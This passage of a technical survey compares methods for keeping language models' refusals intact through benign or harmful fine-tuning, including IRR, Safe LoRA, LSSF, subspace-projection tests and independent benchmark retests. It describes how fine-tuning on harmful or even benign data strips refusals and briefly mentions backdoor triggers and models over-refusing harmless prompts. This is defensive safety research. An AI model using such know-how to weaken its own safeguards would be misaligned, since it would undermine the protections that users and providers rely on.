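IRR (Identify, Remove and Recalibrate), by Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), also works on single weights. It compares the sign of the change fine-tuning made to each weight with the sign of the corresponding entry in a safety vector like RESTA's. A change with the opposite sign moves that weight away from safety. IRR also uses Fisher information to score how much each weight matters, and removes the changes that oppose the safety vector in high-scoring weights.

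In the toy layer, the safety vector has rows (−3, 0) and (−1, 0), and the update has rows (4, 1) and (2, 3). The signs disagree in the first column, so the rule would remove the 4 and the 2. The remaining update equals the null-space projection of the original update and causes no shift on the harmful input. In a real layer, an update unrelated to safety would disagree in sign with the safety vector in about half of its entries by chance. The sign test alone would therefore remove about half of a harmless update, so the importance score has to narrow the selection.

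Removing a change disturbs the weights that had adapted to it, and the recalibration step tries to make up for this. It relies on the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix that describes how a loss curves around the current weights. The standard formula, which comes from research on pruning networks, says that removing change δ_q should come with an adjustment to all the weights of

−(δ_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q

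where e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The two-weight timing model shows what this can achieve. Free training ended at (1, 1), and removing the second change gives (1, 0), with a task loss of 0.5. There H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so H⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and the adjustment is

−(1/2) · (−1, 2) = (0.5, −1)

This leads to (1.5, 0), with a task loss of 0.25, which is the same solution that constrained training reached. In this model at least, a repair that uses H after training can recover the full advantage of acting early. But like constrained training, the repair does more harm than plain removal when the allowed direction isn't entirely safe.

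In a real network the recovery can only be partial. The formula is exact for a quadratic loss, but a network's loss is roughly quadratic only near the current weights, so removing many large changes at once takes the model outside the region where H is accurate. H for a whole model is also impossible to store, so the formula must be applied layer by layer, which misses adjustments in one layer that would compensate for changes in another. The formula also protects behaviour only on the examples used to compute H. To recover task performance, those examples must resemble the customer's data, whereas averaging, RESTA and SafeMERGE don't need such examples once their settings are fixed.

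*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2025), the published version of Wu and colleagues' paper, reports that IRR made fine-tuned models much safer against both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks while maintaining their task performance. The results held for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

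## Whether any subspace carries safety alone

Most of the methods so far, whether applied during or after fine-tuning, assume that some directions matter a great deal for refusals and little for the customer's task. Safe LoRA and AsFT look for these directions in the alignment matrix, while SaLoRA and GuardSpace look in the activations from harmful prompts. If such directions exist, a provider can protect them with little effect on the task, but if refusals and task skills depend on the same directions, protecting refusals also restricts what the model can learn for the task.

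A method's good results could also come from shrinking the update or choosing the right layers, so they don't prove the assumption. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) therefore tested it directly in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*.

### Projecting useful and harmful updates

They used five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5. They trained all the weights of each aligned model for one epoch on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples. For each layer, they found the k strongest output directions of the alignment matrix V, made them the columns of U_k, and formed the projector P = U_kU_kᵀ. This projector keeps only some of V's directions, so it doesn't reduce to the identity matrix as Safe LoRA's exact projector did.

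The projector can either keep the part of an update along the alignment directions or remove it:

keep: W_aligned + PΔW

remove: W_aligned + (I − P)ΔW

As controls, Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the projections with k randomly chosen singular directions of V, and with directions from a random matrix. These controls remove about as much of the update as P does, so any difference in results must come from which directions the projector keeps. The tests of Safe LoRA and AsFT included no such control.

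They first measured the fraction of each update's energy that the projection kept, ‖PΔW‖²/‖ΔW‖². This fraction rose in proportion to the number of directions, so a quarter of the directions kept roughly a quarter of the energy. The result was the same for maths and harmful updates, and for the top alignment directions and random ones. By this test, harmful updates are no closer to perpendicular to V than maths updates are, which undercuts AsFT's argument that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular.

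The effects on behaviour were less even. The table shows the results when the projector kept a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is the maths-trained model's score on GSM8K. The harmful score is GPT-4o-mini's mean rating, from 1 to 5, of the responses to AdvBench from the model trained on harmful examples. The random quarter comes from V's own directions.

| Model | Accuracy: aligned → fine-tuned | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harmful score: aligned → fine-tuned | Top quarter | Random quarter |
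|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

The top directions generally kept more of both the maths gain and the harm than random ones did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on the model, whatever its purpose. The projector filters a layer's outputs, so perhaps later layers respond more strongly to changes in those directions.

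The symmetry isn't exact. Averaged over the five models, the top quarter kept 29% of the maths gain and 37% of the added harm, compared with 19% and 17% for a random quarter (calculated from rounded scores). The alignment directions may therefore carry slightly more of the harm than of the task. That would count against Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update along V on the assumption that this part is safe.

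Small differences in these scores may not mean much. With 99% of the directions kept, Llama-2's harmful score was between 3.03 and 3.15 for all three kinds of subspace, although the full update gave 3.41.

### Separating harm from a mixed update

A provider usually has to repair a single update that both improves task performance and damages safety. To imitate this, Ponkshe and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update along the top alignment directions. They report that accuracy and harmfulness fell together as they removed more directions. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. A filter built from the top directions would therefore be worse than a random one.

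However, the paper's text describes removing directions, while the caption of the table for this experiment describes keeping them, and the table's results seem to match the caption. At a fraction of 1%, Llama-3.2-1B has an accuracy of 14% and a harmful score of 2.84, almost the same as the aligned model. At 99%, it has 33% and 3.45, close to the fine-tuned model's 37% and 3.60. Removing only 1% of the directions should have left the fine-tuned model nearly unchanged. The claim about removal rests on the paper's plots instead.

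The table is still useful because Safe LoRA is meant to keep the part along V. The alignment directions had no consistent advantage over random ones. On Llama-3.2-1B, keeping the top half of the directions gave an accuracy of 25% and a harmful score of 3.05, compared with 22% and 3.03 for a random half. On the smallest Qwen model, the top half gave 52% and 1.79, compared with 53% and 1.63 for a random half. On Llama, either half kept a larger share of the maths gain than of the added harm, which plain averaging can also do.

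Some of the Llama-2 figures look wrong. The five harmful scores for the top directions are identical to those for the random matrix. Six of the ten control scores also match those from the purely harmful run to two decimals, even though the training data differed. Similar repeats appear for the two larger Qwen models. Some of these values were probably copied by mistake, so the mixed-data table deserves less weight than the separate maths and harmful runs.

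V may fail only because it also contains everything else the model learned in instruction tuning. To check this, Ponkshe and colleagues trained base versions of the two Llama models on safe responses alone and used the resulting change in place of V. The results followed the same pattern, but the test was weak because the safety-tuned models had little safety to lose. Their harmful scores were still 3.41 and 3.54, and harmful fine-tuning raised them by only 0.3 to 0.4. Results were similar for a version of Llama-3.2-1B that they safety-tuned with DPO.

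They also projected one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model, and none of the ten layers they tried separated safety from maths. In further tests on two Qwen models, general knowledge held steady and the projected models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts. Changes in the harmful score therefore can't be explained by models becoming incoherent or refusing everything.

### How much the subspaces overlap

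The top directions of V might simply be the wrong place to look. If safety has a subspace anywhere, one would expect alignment, which teaches refusals, and harmful fine-tuning, which removes them, to change the same directions. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with each other. For each update, they took the strongest output directions, enough to hold a chosen share of its energy, and made them the columns of a matrix Q. The overlap of two updates is

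‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖_F² / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. The floor and a wall of a room are planes that share one line, so their overlap is ½. This is less than it sounds, because two random planes in three dimensions have an expected overlap of ⅔. In general, the expected overlap of random subspaces is max(k₁, k₂)/d, where d is the number of dimensions.

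All the pairs of updates overlapped more than they would by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the most similar pair in any layer of any model. The maths and harmful updates overlapped more, even though they have nothing obvious in common.

The maths and harmful updates both started from the same aligned weights and used the same training settings for one epoch, whereas the alignment update came from the developers' own, much longer training. That shared setup alone could make the maths and harmful updates look alike. The measure also gives most weight to high-energy directions, so it could miss a few weak directions that determine whether the model refuses.

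Ponkshe and colleagues then applied the same measure to activations. They ran 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model and compared the hidden states at the last generated token. The hidden states from the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the maths prompts. Replacing the maths prompts with harmless ones from a refusal dataset gave the same result on the smallest Qwen model.

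A model may still be able to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones when their activation subspaces overlap heavily. Suppose benign prompts produce the activations (1, 1) and (2, 1), and harmful prompts produce (1, −1) and (2, −1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign of the second coordinate separates the two pairs perfectly. SaLoRA's linear probes could also separate harmful prompts from benign ones. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that moving activations along certain directions can switch refusals on or off in a given model, but they reject the stronger claim that a stable, low-dimensional subspace holds safety and nothing else.

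The overlap still matters for null-space methods. The harmful activations in the example use both coordinates, so an adapter has no direction left to learn in, even with a perfect classifier.

### LSSF's low-rank safety subspace

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) claim nearly the opposite: that aligned models have a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general capabilities. Like RESTA, their method, Low-Rank Safety Subspace Fusion, repairs a fine-tuned model by adding a safety vector, but it filters the vector first.

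They make the vector, δ, from a harmful twin trained on 500 examples. They then run 128 harmful prompts with refusals through the aligned model, collect each layer's outputs, standardise them, and find their strongest directions. With the top r directions as the columns of U_r, the repaired weights are

W_fine-tuned + α · U_rU_rᵀδ

where α sets the strength. SaLoRA finds its protected directions in much the same way, but removes them from the customer's update. LSSF leaves that update alone and keeps only these directions in the vector it adds. It also gives stronger directions more weight. In the main settings the strongest gets a weight of 1.5, and because the formula applies the weight twice, that part of δ grows by a factor of 2.25.

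LSSF uses an entropy to set the number of directions r separately for each layer. Let pᵢ be direction i's share of the energy in the standardised outputs. LSSF adds up −pᵢ log pᵢ from the strongest direction down and stops when the running total passes a share η of the full sum. Suppose four directions hold 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the energy. With logarithms to base 2, they contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375, which sum to 1.75. For η = 0.7, the first two directions reach only 57% of the total, so the rule keeps three, which reach 79%. A rule based on energy alone would keep only two, which hold 75% of the energy. The entropy rule gives weak directions more influence, so it tends to keep more of them.

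"Low-rank" may be an overstatement here. Zhou and colleagues report that, at η = 0.9, two matrices in the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B differ by more than 30% in the share of directions kept. If they mean percentage points, one of those matrices keeps more than 30% of its directions.

The repair itself worked very well. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the harmful score first in each cell and the task score second. The harmful score is the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts. The task score is accuracy for news and questions, and overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L) for medical dialogue.

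| Task | No repair | RESTA | Lisa | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, LoRA | 78 / 86 | 29 / 69 | 5 / 80 | 0 / 85 |
| Question topics, LoRA | 78 / 63 | 40 / 25 | 8 / 45 | 1 / 64 |
| Medical dialogue, all weights | 76 / 53 | 4 / 27 | 3 / 31 | 1 / 50 |

LSSF restored refusals almost completely and lost at most three points of task score, while RESTA lost 17 to 38. On Qwen-2.5-7B, LSSF scored clearly higher than RESTA on two of the three tasks. Zhou and colleagues report that larger amounts of harmful training data made no significant difference.

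Another of their experiments bears more directly on separability. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on jailbreak data to make it safer, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98%. But its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 68.3 to 20.0, and its instruction-following score fell from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the filtered part of this change to the original model, the refusal rate was again 98%, but the BBH score was 68.5 and the instruction-following score was 81.9. At least some of the benefit of safety training could evidently be separated from its side effects.

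The argument for why this happens is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues use a standard result to show that the top r directions give the best low-rank approximation of the layer's outputs on harmful prompts. They then assume that the largest parts of those outputs are the ones related to safety. But the outputs also encode grammar, topic and everything else the model needs to write a refusal, and nothing in the mathematics implies that the parts related to safety are the largest.

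The claim that the subspace is stable also rests on indirect evidence. Zhou and colleagues compute the directions once, from the aligned model, and show that the repair works after several kinds of fine-tuning. They don't compare the directions before and after fine-tuning. The best check would be to filter δ through random subspaces of the same size, as in Ponkshe and colleagues' control. Without that control, much of LSSF's success could come from the strength of the added vector. Safety improved when Zhou and colleagues kept more directions and when they weighted them more heavily, and both changes make the added vector larger.

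Even if LSSF works for the reason its paper gives, that doesn't contradict the projection tests. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to split a finished update into useful and harmful parts. LSSF doesn't require this split, only an addition that restores refusals without reducing task performance.

### Safety updates learned with LoRA

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, also argue that safety can be separated, in their case from the abilities a model already has. They trained three aligned models to refuse about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, using either LoRA or full training. On Qwen-2.5-7B, LoRA cut attack success on SaladBench from 34.5% to 1.2% and lowered the score on competition maths only from 71.2% to 70.2%. Full training on the same data cut attack success to 0.1% but lowered the maths score to 60.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, full training lowered the score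 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 54.5% to 9.3%, partly because the model began refusing harmless questions. LoRA lowered it only to 53.5%.

To explain the difference, they compared the eight main input directions of the safety update with those of the original weights, taking the largest cosine in each matrix. In the matrices where a model's update and original weights were most similar, this cosine was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full training. They conclude that LoRA places safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the model's existing abilities.

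A cosine below 0.1 is roughly what unrelated directions would give. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and the largest of the thousands of comparisons in a model would reach about 0.06 by chance. So LoRA's safety update has little relation to the model's strongest directions, but the same could be true of many other updates. The comparison with adapters trained on finance and code is more interesting, because they were more similar to the strongest directions than the safety update was and did more damage to general abilities.

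This still doesn't settle the question for fine-tuning, which depends on whether the safety update overlaps with the *task update*. Suppose a layer's original weights respond mainly to the first of three inputs, while a safety update and a task update both act only on the second. Both updates would be orthogonal to the original weights but would overlap completely with each other. Mou and colleagues also compared only eight directions out of thousands, and a model's abilities surely extend beyond those eight.

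Their measurements of hidden states are more persuasive. Compared with full training, LoRA changed the model's internal states less on benign prompts and more on jailbreak prompts. The two methods could differ in how much they affect each kind of prompt even if no set of output directions belonged to safety alone.

### Which methods the negative result reaches

The projection tests count most directly against Safe LoRA's explanation of why it works, because the alignment directions were no safer than random ones. Safe LoRA can still lower harmful scores by nearly deleting the updates in the layers it selects. The same doubt applies to CSULoRA, which relies on the same matrix, although it filters inputs as well as outputs, which Ponkshe and colleagues didn't test.

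AsFT shares the assumption about V but acts during training, when the model can still learn the task another way. Ponkshe and colleagues projected only finished updates, so they didn't test acting during training. Their results still suggest that AsFT's benefit comes mainly from limiting the update's size. The algebra of AsFT's substitute matrix already made this likely.

They name SaLoRA as another method that depends on a safety subspace, but didn't test its directions, which come from activations. SPF relies on an even weaker assumption because it keeps recomputing its safety directions. It can work if safety is sensitive to particular directions at each step, even if those directions change and also matter for other things. RESTA, LSSF and TRACE add something to the model instead of splitting the customer's update, so the negative result doesn't rule them out either.

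GuardSpace's guarantee doesn't require a subspace that contains only safety, although any overlap between harmful and benign prompts makes the task harder to learn. The overlap with maths that Kim and colleagues measured for WSR-Tune suggests the same problem. But GuardSpace's adapters still learned their tasks well in the directions that the projector left open. A method of this kind may only need to leave the model enough room to learn the task in other directions.

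## Retesting the repair methods under common conditions

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. They chose the tasks, settings and safety tests, and had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which proposes a new training-time method, runs Safe LoRA, SaLoRA, SafeGrad and AsFT at one fixed setting each. It keeps Safe LoRA's threshold at 0.5 throughout, a value that CSULoRA's developers had found to work on a Gemma model but fail on a Llama model. Two studies from 2026 retest existing methods instead. A study published in June by Canada's National Research Council covers Safe LoRA, and SafeTune, published in September, covers both families.

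### Choosing checkpoints by task accuracy

Vishnubhotla and colleagues carried out the June study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They fine-tuned four aligned models (Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) on each of five benign datasets. For each model and dataset, they tried LoRA at ranks 16 and 64, either on the query and value matrices alone or on all linear layers, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each of five epochs. This produced 20 plain LoRA checkpoints per model and dataset. They then applied Safe LoRA, which projects a finished adapter towards the alignment matrix.

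A program can check the answers in four of the datasets: GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). The fifth, Alpaca, has no standard accuracy measure. The harmful score is the percentage of a model's responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, measured on 1,840 unsafe prompts.

For plain LoRA, the comparison uses the checkpoint with the highest task accuracy, since a customer would normally keep that one. This is fairer than fixing the rank, layers and epochs in advance, because those settings affect both accuracy and safety and may decide the result by accident. For instance, if the fixed settings train one method too little, that method will look safe only because the model has barely changed.

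For Safe LoRA, they report both the most accurate checkpoint and the safest one. The table below covers the two datasets that require written reasoning, and each cell shows the harmful score followed by task accuracy.

| Model and task | Aligned | Plain LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, GSM8K | 9.39 / 9.70 | 11.23 / 35.78 | 7.23 / 32.68 | 5.74 / 31.08 |
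| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 5.11 / 45.94 | 6.93 / 68.46 | 3.18 / 67.78 | 2.50 / 49.73 |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 27.01 / 57.70 | 8.46 / 72.78 | 6.94 / 79.08 | 6.59 / 78.09 |
| Qwen-8B, GSM8K | 6.80 / 44.43 | 7.03 / 76.80 | 5.86 / 81.58 | 5.11 / 70.96 |
| Llama-1B, Science10k | 9.39 / 26.13 | 10.76 / 55.40 | 8.27 / 47.40 | 5.98 / 46.33 |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 5.11 / 48.07 | 3.62 / 74.07 | 6.72 / 69.93 | 3.29 / 67.73 |
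| Qwen-4B, Science10k | 27.01 / 29.47 | 14.15 / 75.27 | 8.31 / 76.80 | 8.31 / 76.80 |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 6.80 / 23.73 | 5.71 / 77.73 | 9.74 / 75.93 | 6.57 / 67.80 |

For Llama-8B on GSM8K, Safe LoRA's results depend heavily on which checkpoint is chosen. The safest checkpoint loses most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, scoring 49.73% when the aligned model already scored 45.94%. The most accurate checkpoint loses less than a point of accuracy and still cuts the harmful score by more than half. The safest checkpoint gives only about a dozen fewer harmful responses out of 1,840, too small an improvement to justify losing 18 points of accuracy.

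### Where Safe LoRA costs accuracy

Averaged over the eight rows, the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint had a harmful score 1.5 points lower than plain LoRA's and an accuracy 0.6 points lower. The safest checkpoint's harmful score was 3.0 points lower and its accuracy 6.0 points lower. However, results differed between the model families. Both Llama models lost accuracy on both tasks, with Llama-1B losing at least 8 points on Science10k. Qwen-4B improved on both measures in both tasks. Qwen-8B improved on both measures with GSM8K but got worse on both with Science10k.

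Checkpoint selection alone can't explain Qwen-4B's improvement on GSM8K. No plain LoRA checkpoint scored above 72.78%, so the projection itself must have added at least 6.3 points to the checkpoint that reached 79.08%. The projection may have corrected for fine-tuning that moved the weights too far, which also seems to have happened where averaging with the aligned model raised task scores. Or it may have helped the model put its answer in the format that the scoring program expected. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say that format differences could have made them underestimate accuracy.

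The rise in Qwen-8B's harmful score on Science10k, from 5.71% to 9.74%, is harder to interpret because the most accurate checkpoints before and after the repair may differ in rank, layers or epoch. Harmful scores tended to peak in the first epoch or two, so some of the rise could come from comparing different epochs. Still, the lowest score among all the repaired checkpoints was 6.57%, so the repair can't have made the 5.71% checkpoint safer.

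The comparison has no column for the safest plain LoRA checkpoint, so part of Safe LoRA's advantage in the last column could come from selecting for safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also didn't vary Safe LoRA's threshold, and a different one might have given a better trade-off on the Llama models.

Choosing each method's most accurate checkpoint doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either. Across the four checkable datasets, the best Safe LoRA and plain LoRA checkpoints were within about a point of each other in accuracy in nine of sixteen cases, eight of them on ARC or BoolQ. On BoolQ, Safe LoRA brought no real safety benefit at these nearly equal accuracies. Its harmful score was 0.02 points lower than plain LoRA's on one model and up to 2.24 points higher on the other three. On ARC, Safe LoRA seemed to help a lot, cutting Qwen-4B's harmful score from 48.74% to 5.75%, but the meaning of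 that drop depends on what the score was measuring.

### When a safety score measures something else

ARC's correct answers are single letters, and some models trained on them began to answer everything that way. A Qwen-4B checkpoint answered safety questions mostly with single characters, and Llama Guard judged many of these answers unsafe. When someone asked a Llama-8B model trained on BoolQ for help destroying the evidence of a murder, it replied only "FALSE", which couldn't help anyone do harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the score reflects lost capability in these cases, and suggest that the exchanges were too unlike Llama Guard's training data.

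Because of this fault, any method that leaves the model able to write sentences gets a better score. Safe LoRA restored some of that ability on the Llama models, perhaps just by removing part of the update, and this could explain much of the apparent safety gain on ARC. A model trained with a training-time method might learn the one-letter format perfectly, produce nothing harmful and still get a terrible score, which would bias a comparison in favour of post-hoc repair.

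The same problem could affect many other studies. The AsFT, GuardSpace and CWAC papers all test on film-review sentiment and news topics, where the correct answer is a short label. The CWAC paper uses only benign data in its main tests, yet it reports average harmful scores of 42% to 66% after ordinary fine-tuning. Stray labels might account for some of that, though nobody seems to have checked. Rules that look for refusal phrases can also mistake the answer "C" for a harmful one, because it doesn't contain such a phrase. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Among their Qwen-4B checkpoints, harmful scores rose with perplexity.

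A model can also give a safe answer without refusing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the Alpaca models' responses for harmfulness with Llama Guard and for compliance with the request using the judge from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, and on Llama-1B the two moved in opposite directions between the first and fifth epochs.

The choice of measure could reverse a ranking. Suppose a model trained under a constraint refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful answers to the other 10, while a repaired model refuses 70, gives harmless advice in response to 25 and gives harmful answers to 5. The constrained model ranks higher if the measure is refusals, but lower if it is harmful answers. A refusal measure would probably favour methods such as GuardSpace, which preserve the aligned model's behaviour, if that model usually refuses harmful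 requests.

Measured safety also depends on the choice of prompts. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B was much safer than the original aligned model on SORRY-Bench's prompts but less safe on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails. If one developer tested a constraint on the SORRY-Bench prompts and another tested a repair on the BeaverTails prompts, the first could report an improvement over the original model and the second would report lasting damage, even if the two methods worked equally well.

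Seth and colleagues found an even larger disagreement in SafeTune. One Llama-8B model, fine-tuned on medical data, refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. The two benchmarks used different prompts and different ways of identifying refusals. HarmBench uses a trained classifier, while AdvBench checks responses against a list of refusal phrases, so it would not count a medical model's polite refusal if the wording wasn't on the list.

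Even with the same judge and prompts, results vary partly by chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, a Llama-1B model complied with 73% to 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Scores also varied when they retested the same model, because its responses were partly random. With 1,840 prompts, sampling error is only about half a percentage point for a harmful score near 5%, but variation between training runs can be much larger. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report the spread across LoRA settings but not across seeds, so their differences of a point or two could easily be noise.

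### SafeTune's comparison of both families

SafeTune is a software library in which Seth and colleagues reimplemented methods from many papers. They checked each implementation against the original description and any released code. The post-hoc methods include Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE, RESTA, LSSF, Safe Delta and whole-model averaging. The training-time methods include AsFT, SaLoRA, SafeGrad, Lisa and Vaccine. GuardSpace, CWAC, SPF and WSR-Tune aren't on the paper's list of representative methods.

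Every model and dataset gets the same benign fine-tuning recipe, with rank-16 LoRA, one learning rate and one random seed. The average refusal rate covers seven benchmarks, each with its own judge. A separate test counts refusals of harmless prompts that sound alarming, so refusing those can't raise a model's average.

The table gives average refusal rates for the paper's four illustrative settings. Task arithmetic repairs the model after fine-tuning by adding a safety vector to its weights. "SafeGrad/Vaccine" is the paper's label for its training-time entry. NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains the fine-tuned model to make harmful answers less likely.

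| Setting | Aligned | No repair | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad/Vaccine | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

NPO, like the patch, starts from the damaged model, yet it beat the training-time method on both code settings. The patch's weaker results after serious damage may therefore be due to the lack of further training rather than to late repair, so they don't necessarily favour acting early. However, the table doesn't show how NPO affected task accuracy, so its high refusal rates may have come with a loss of accuracy.

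Many of the scores are also well above the aligned model's, so these methods do more than preserve or restore refusals. Seth and colleagues make the patch's safety vector by giving a model extra preference training on helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding that vector gives the customer's model some of the effect of that training.

Seth and colleagues decline to rank the families. Within the post-hoc family, the three best patches were within 0.3 percentage points of each other over eight combinations of model and dataset, too close to rank from single runs. Within the training-time family, AsFT, Lisa and five other methods barely beat undefended training, with refusal rates of at most 22% across model families. AsFT did far worse than its developers' results suggested it would. The low refusal rates are also strange because 15 of the 16 unprotected models in SafeTune's main drift test refused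 more than 22%. The undefended runs in this comparison must have differed from those models, but the paper doesn't explain how.

SafeTune also doesn't compare the methods at equal task accuracy. It reports complete capability measurements for only two settings, both on Llama-8B. SafeGrad/Vaccine scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K than the unprotected fine-tuned model, and Safe LoRA matched that gain. This comes close to such a comparison, but the paper gives no corresponding refusal rate for Safe LoRA. Such a large gain over ordinary fine-tuning also suggests that the fixed training recipe wasn't good for accuracy.

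SafeTune's medical case study shows how much a repair method's results can depend on tuning its strength. Fine-tuning a Llama-3B model on patient consultations had lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. Task arithmetic at a strength of 0.2 raised the rate to 72.0% and left accuracy on medical exam questions almost unchanged at 50.0%. At full strength, the same method reduced the refusal rate to 13.5% and accuracy to 20.7%. Using the full-strength version as a baseline could therefore make almost any other method look good.

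### What a fair comparison would need

No independent study appears to have compared the two families at matched task accuracy, though several come close. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) counted 24 recent defences and found that more than 60% had used a combination of datasets that no other defence used. It provides a common test bench, and its first experiments included both Safe LoRA and Lisa, but they measured general knowledge and conversation instead of accuracy on the customer's task. The written results also compare Lisa only with plain LoRA and Vaccine. Lisa was often less safe than plain LoRA after benign training but clearly safer when 30% of the data was harmful, so the ranking of two methods can depend on the share of harmful data.

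*SafeCOMM* (2025) tests Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE on telecommunications models alongside a method that mixes safety examples into the data during training but doesn't restrict the weight changes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, run defences from before, during and after fine-tuning under one protocol. But they test post-hoc defences against backdoors (harmful behaviours set off by a hidden trigger), not on restoring ordinary refusals. *TamperBench* (2026) concentrates on defences built into the model before release, on the grounds that providers can't enforce anything once the weights are public.

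A fair test would start with one aligned model and one dataset, and repeat every run with several seeds. For each method, the researcher would vary the strength of the protection, the rank, the layers and the number of epochs. They would then use validation data to find the settings that keep, say, 95% of plain LoRA's task gain, and choose the safest of those for each method. For Llama-8B on GSM8K, keeping 95% of the gain means an accuracy of at least 67.3%. Safe LoRA's most accurate checkpoint would qualify, with a harmful score of 3.18%, but its safest checkpoint wouldn't. To do better, a training-time method would need a harmful score below 3.18% and an accuracy of at least 67.3%.

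The final scores should come from task questions and harmful prompts that weren't used for selection, because the lowest of 20 noisy scores is low partly by luck. They should measure refusal of harmful requests, harmfulness, coherence, and refusal of harmless requests. Plain LoRA should go through the same selection, both as trained and with the whole adapter scaled down by a single factor. Otherwise a method could score better only because its developers searched more thoroughly for a safe checkpoint, or because it shrank the update.

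This would require many more training runs for training-time methods. With five strengths and five seeds, a post-hoc repair needs five training runs for each choice of rank and layers, since each finished adapter can be repaired at every strength. A training-time constraint needs 25, since each strength requires its own runs. That may be one reason why Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who took the most care over accuracy, tested only a post-hoc method.

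## What each approach needs from the provider

Constraints require the provider to control the training run, and most repairs require something prepared in advance. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) proposes another repair for models that other people have already fine-tuned. The table compares it with the main methods so far.

| Method | Base weights | Harmful prompts or refusals | Extra model | Control of training | Prepared once | Work per job | Adapter or full training |
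|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsFT | Yes | No | No | Yes | Alignment matrix | Penalty at each step | Both |
| SaLoRA | No | Yes | No | Yes | Safety module | Task-specific starting adapter | Adapter |
| GuardSpace | No | Yes | No | Yes | Projector, starting adapter | Projection at each step | Adapter |
| CWAC | No | Yes | Sparse autoencoder | Yes | Autoencoder, projectors | Harmful batch at each step | Full |
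| SPF | No | One refusal | No | Yes | Nothing | Safety gradient at each step | Full |
| SafeGrad | No | Yes | Aligned model, run alongside | Yes | Nothing | Safety gradient at each step | Both |
| WSR-Tune | No | Yes | No | Yes | Rotation, mask | Training with frozen coefficients | Both |
| Safe LoRA | Yes | No | No | No | Alignment matrix | Cosine test, projection | Mainly adapter |
| CSULoRA | Yes | No | No | No | Two projectors | Shrinking three blocks | Adapter |
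| Averaging | No | No | No | No | Nothing | Weighted average | Both |
| RESTA | No | Yes | Harmful twin | No | Safety vector | One addition | Both |
| LSSF | No | Yes | Harmful twin | No | Filtered safety vector | One addition | Both |
| IRR | No | Yes | Harmful twin | No | Safety vector | Removal, recalibration | Both |
| SafeMERGE | Yes | Yes | Safety-tuned adapter | No | Adapter, alignment matrix | Cosine test, merging | Adapter |
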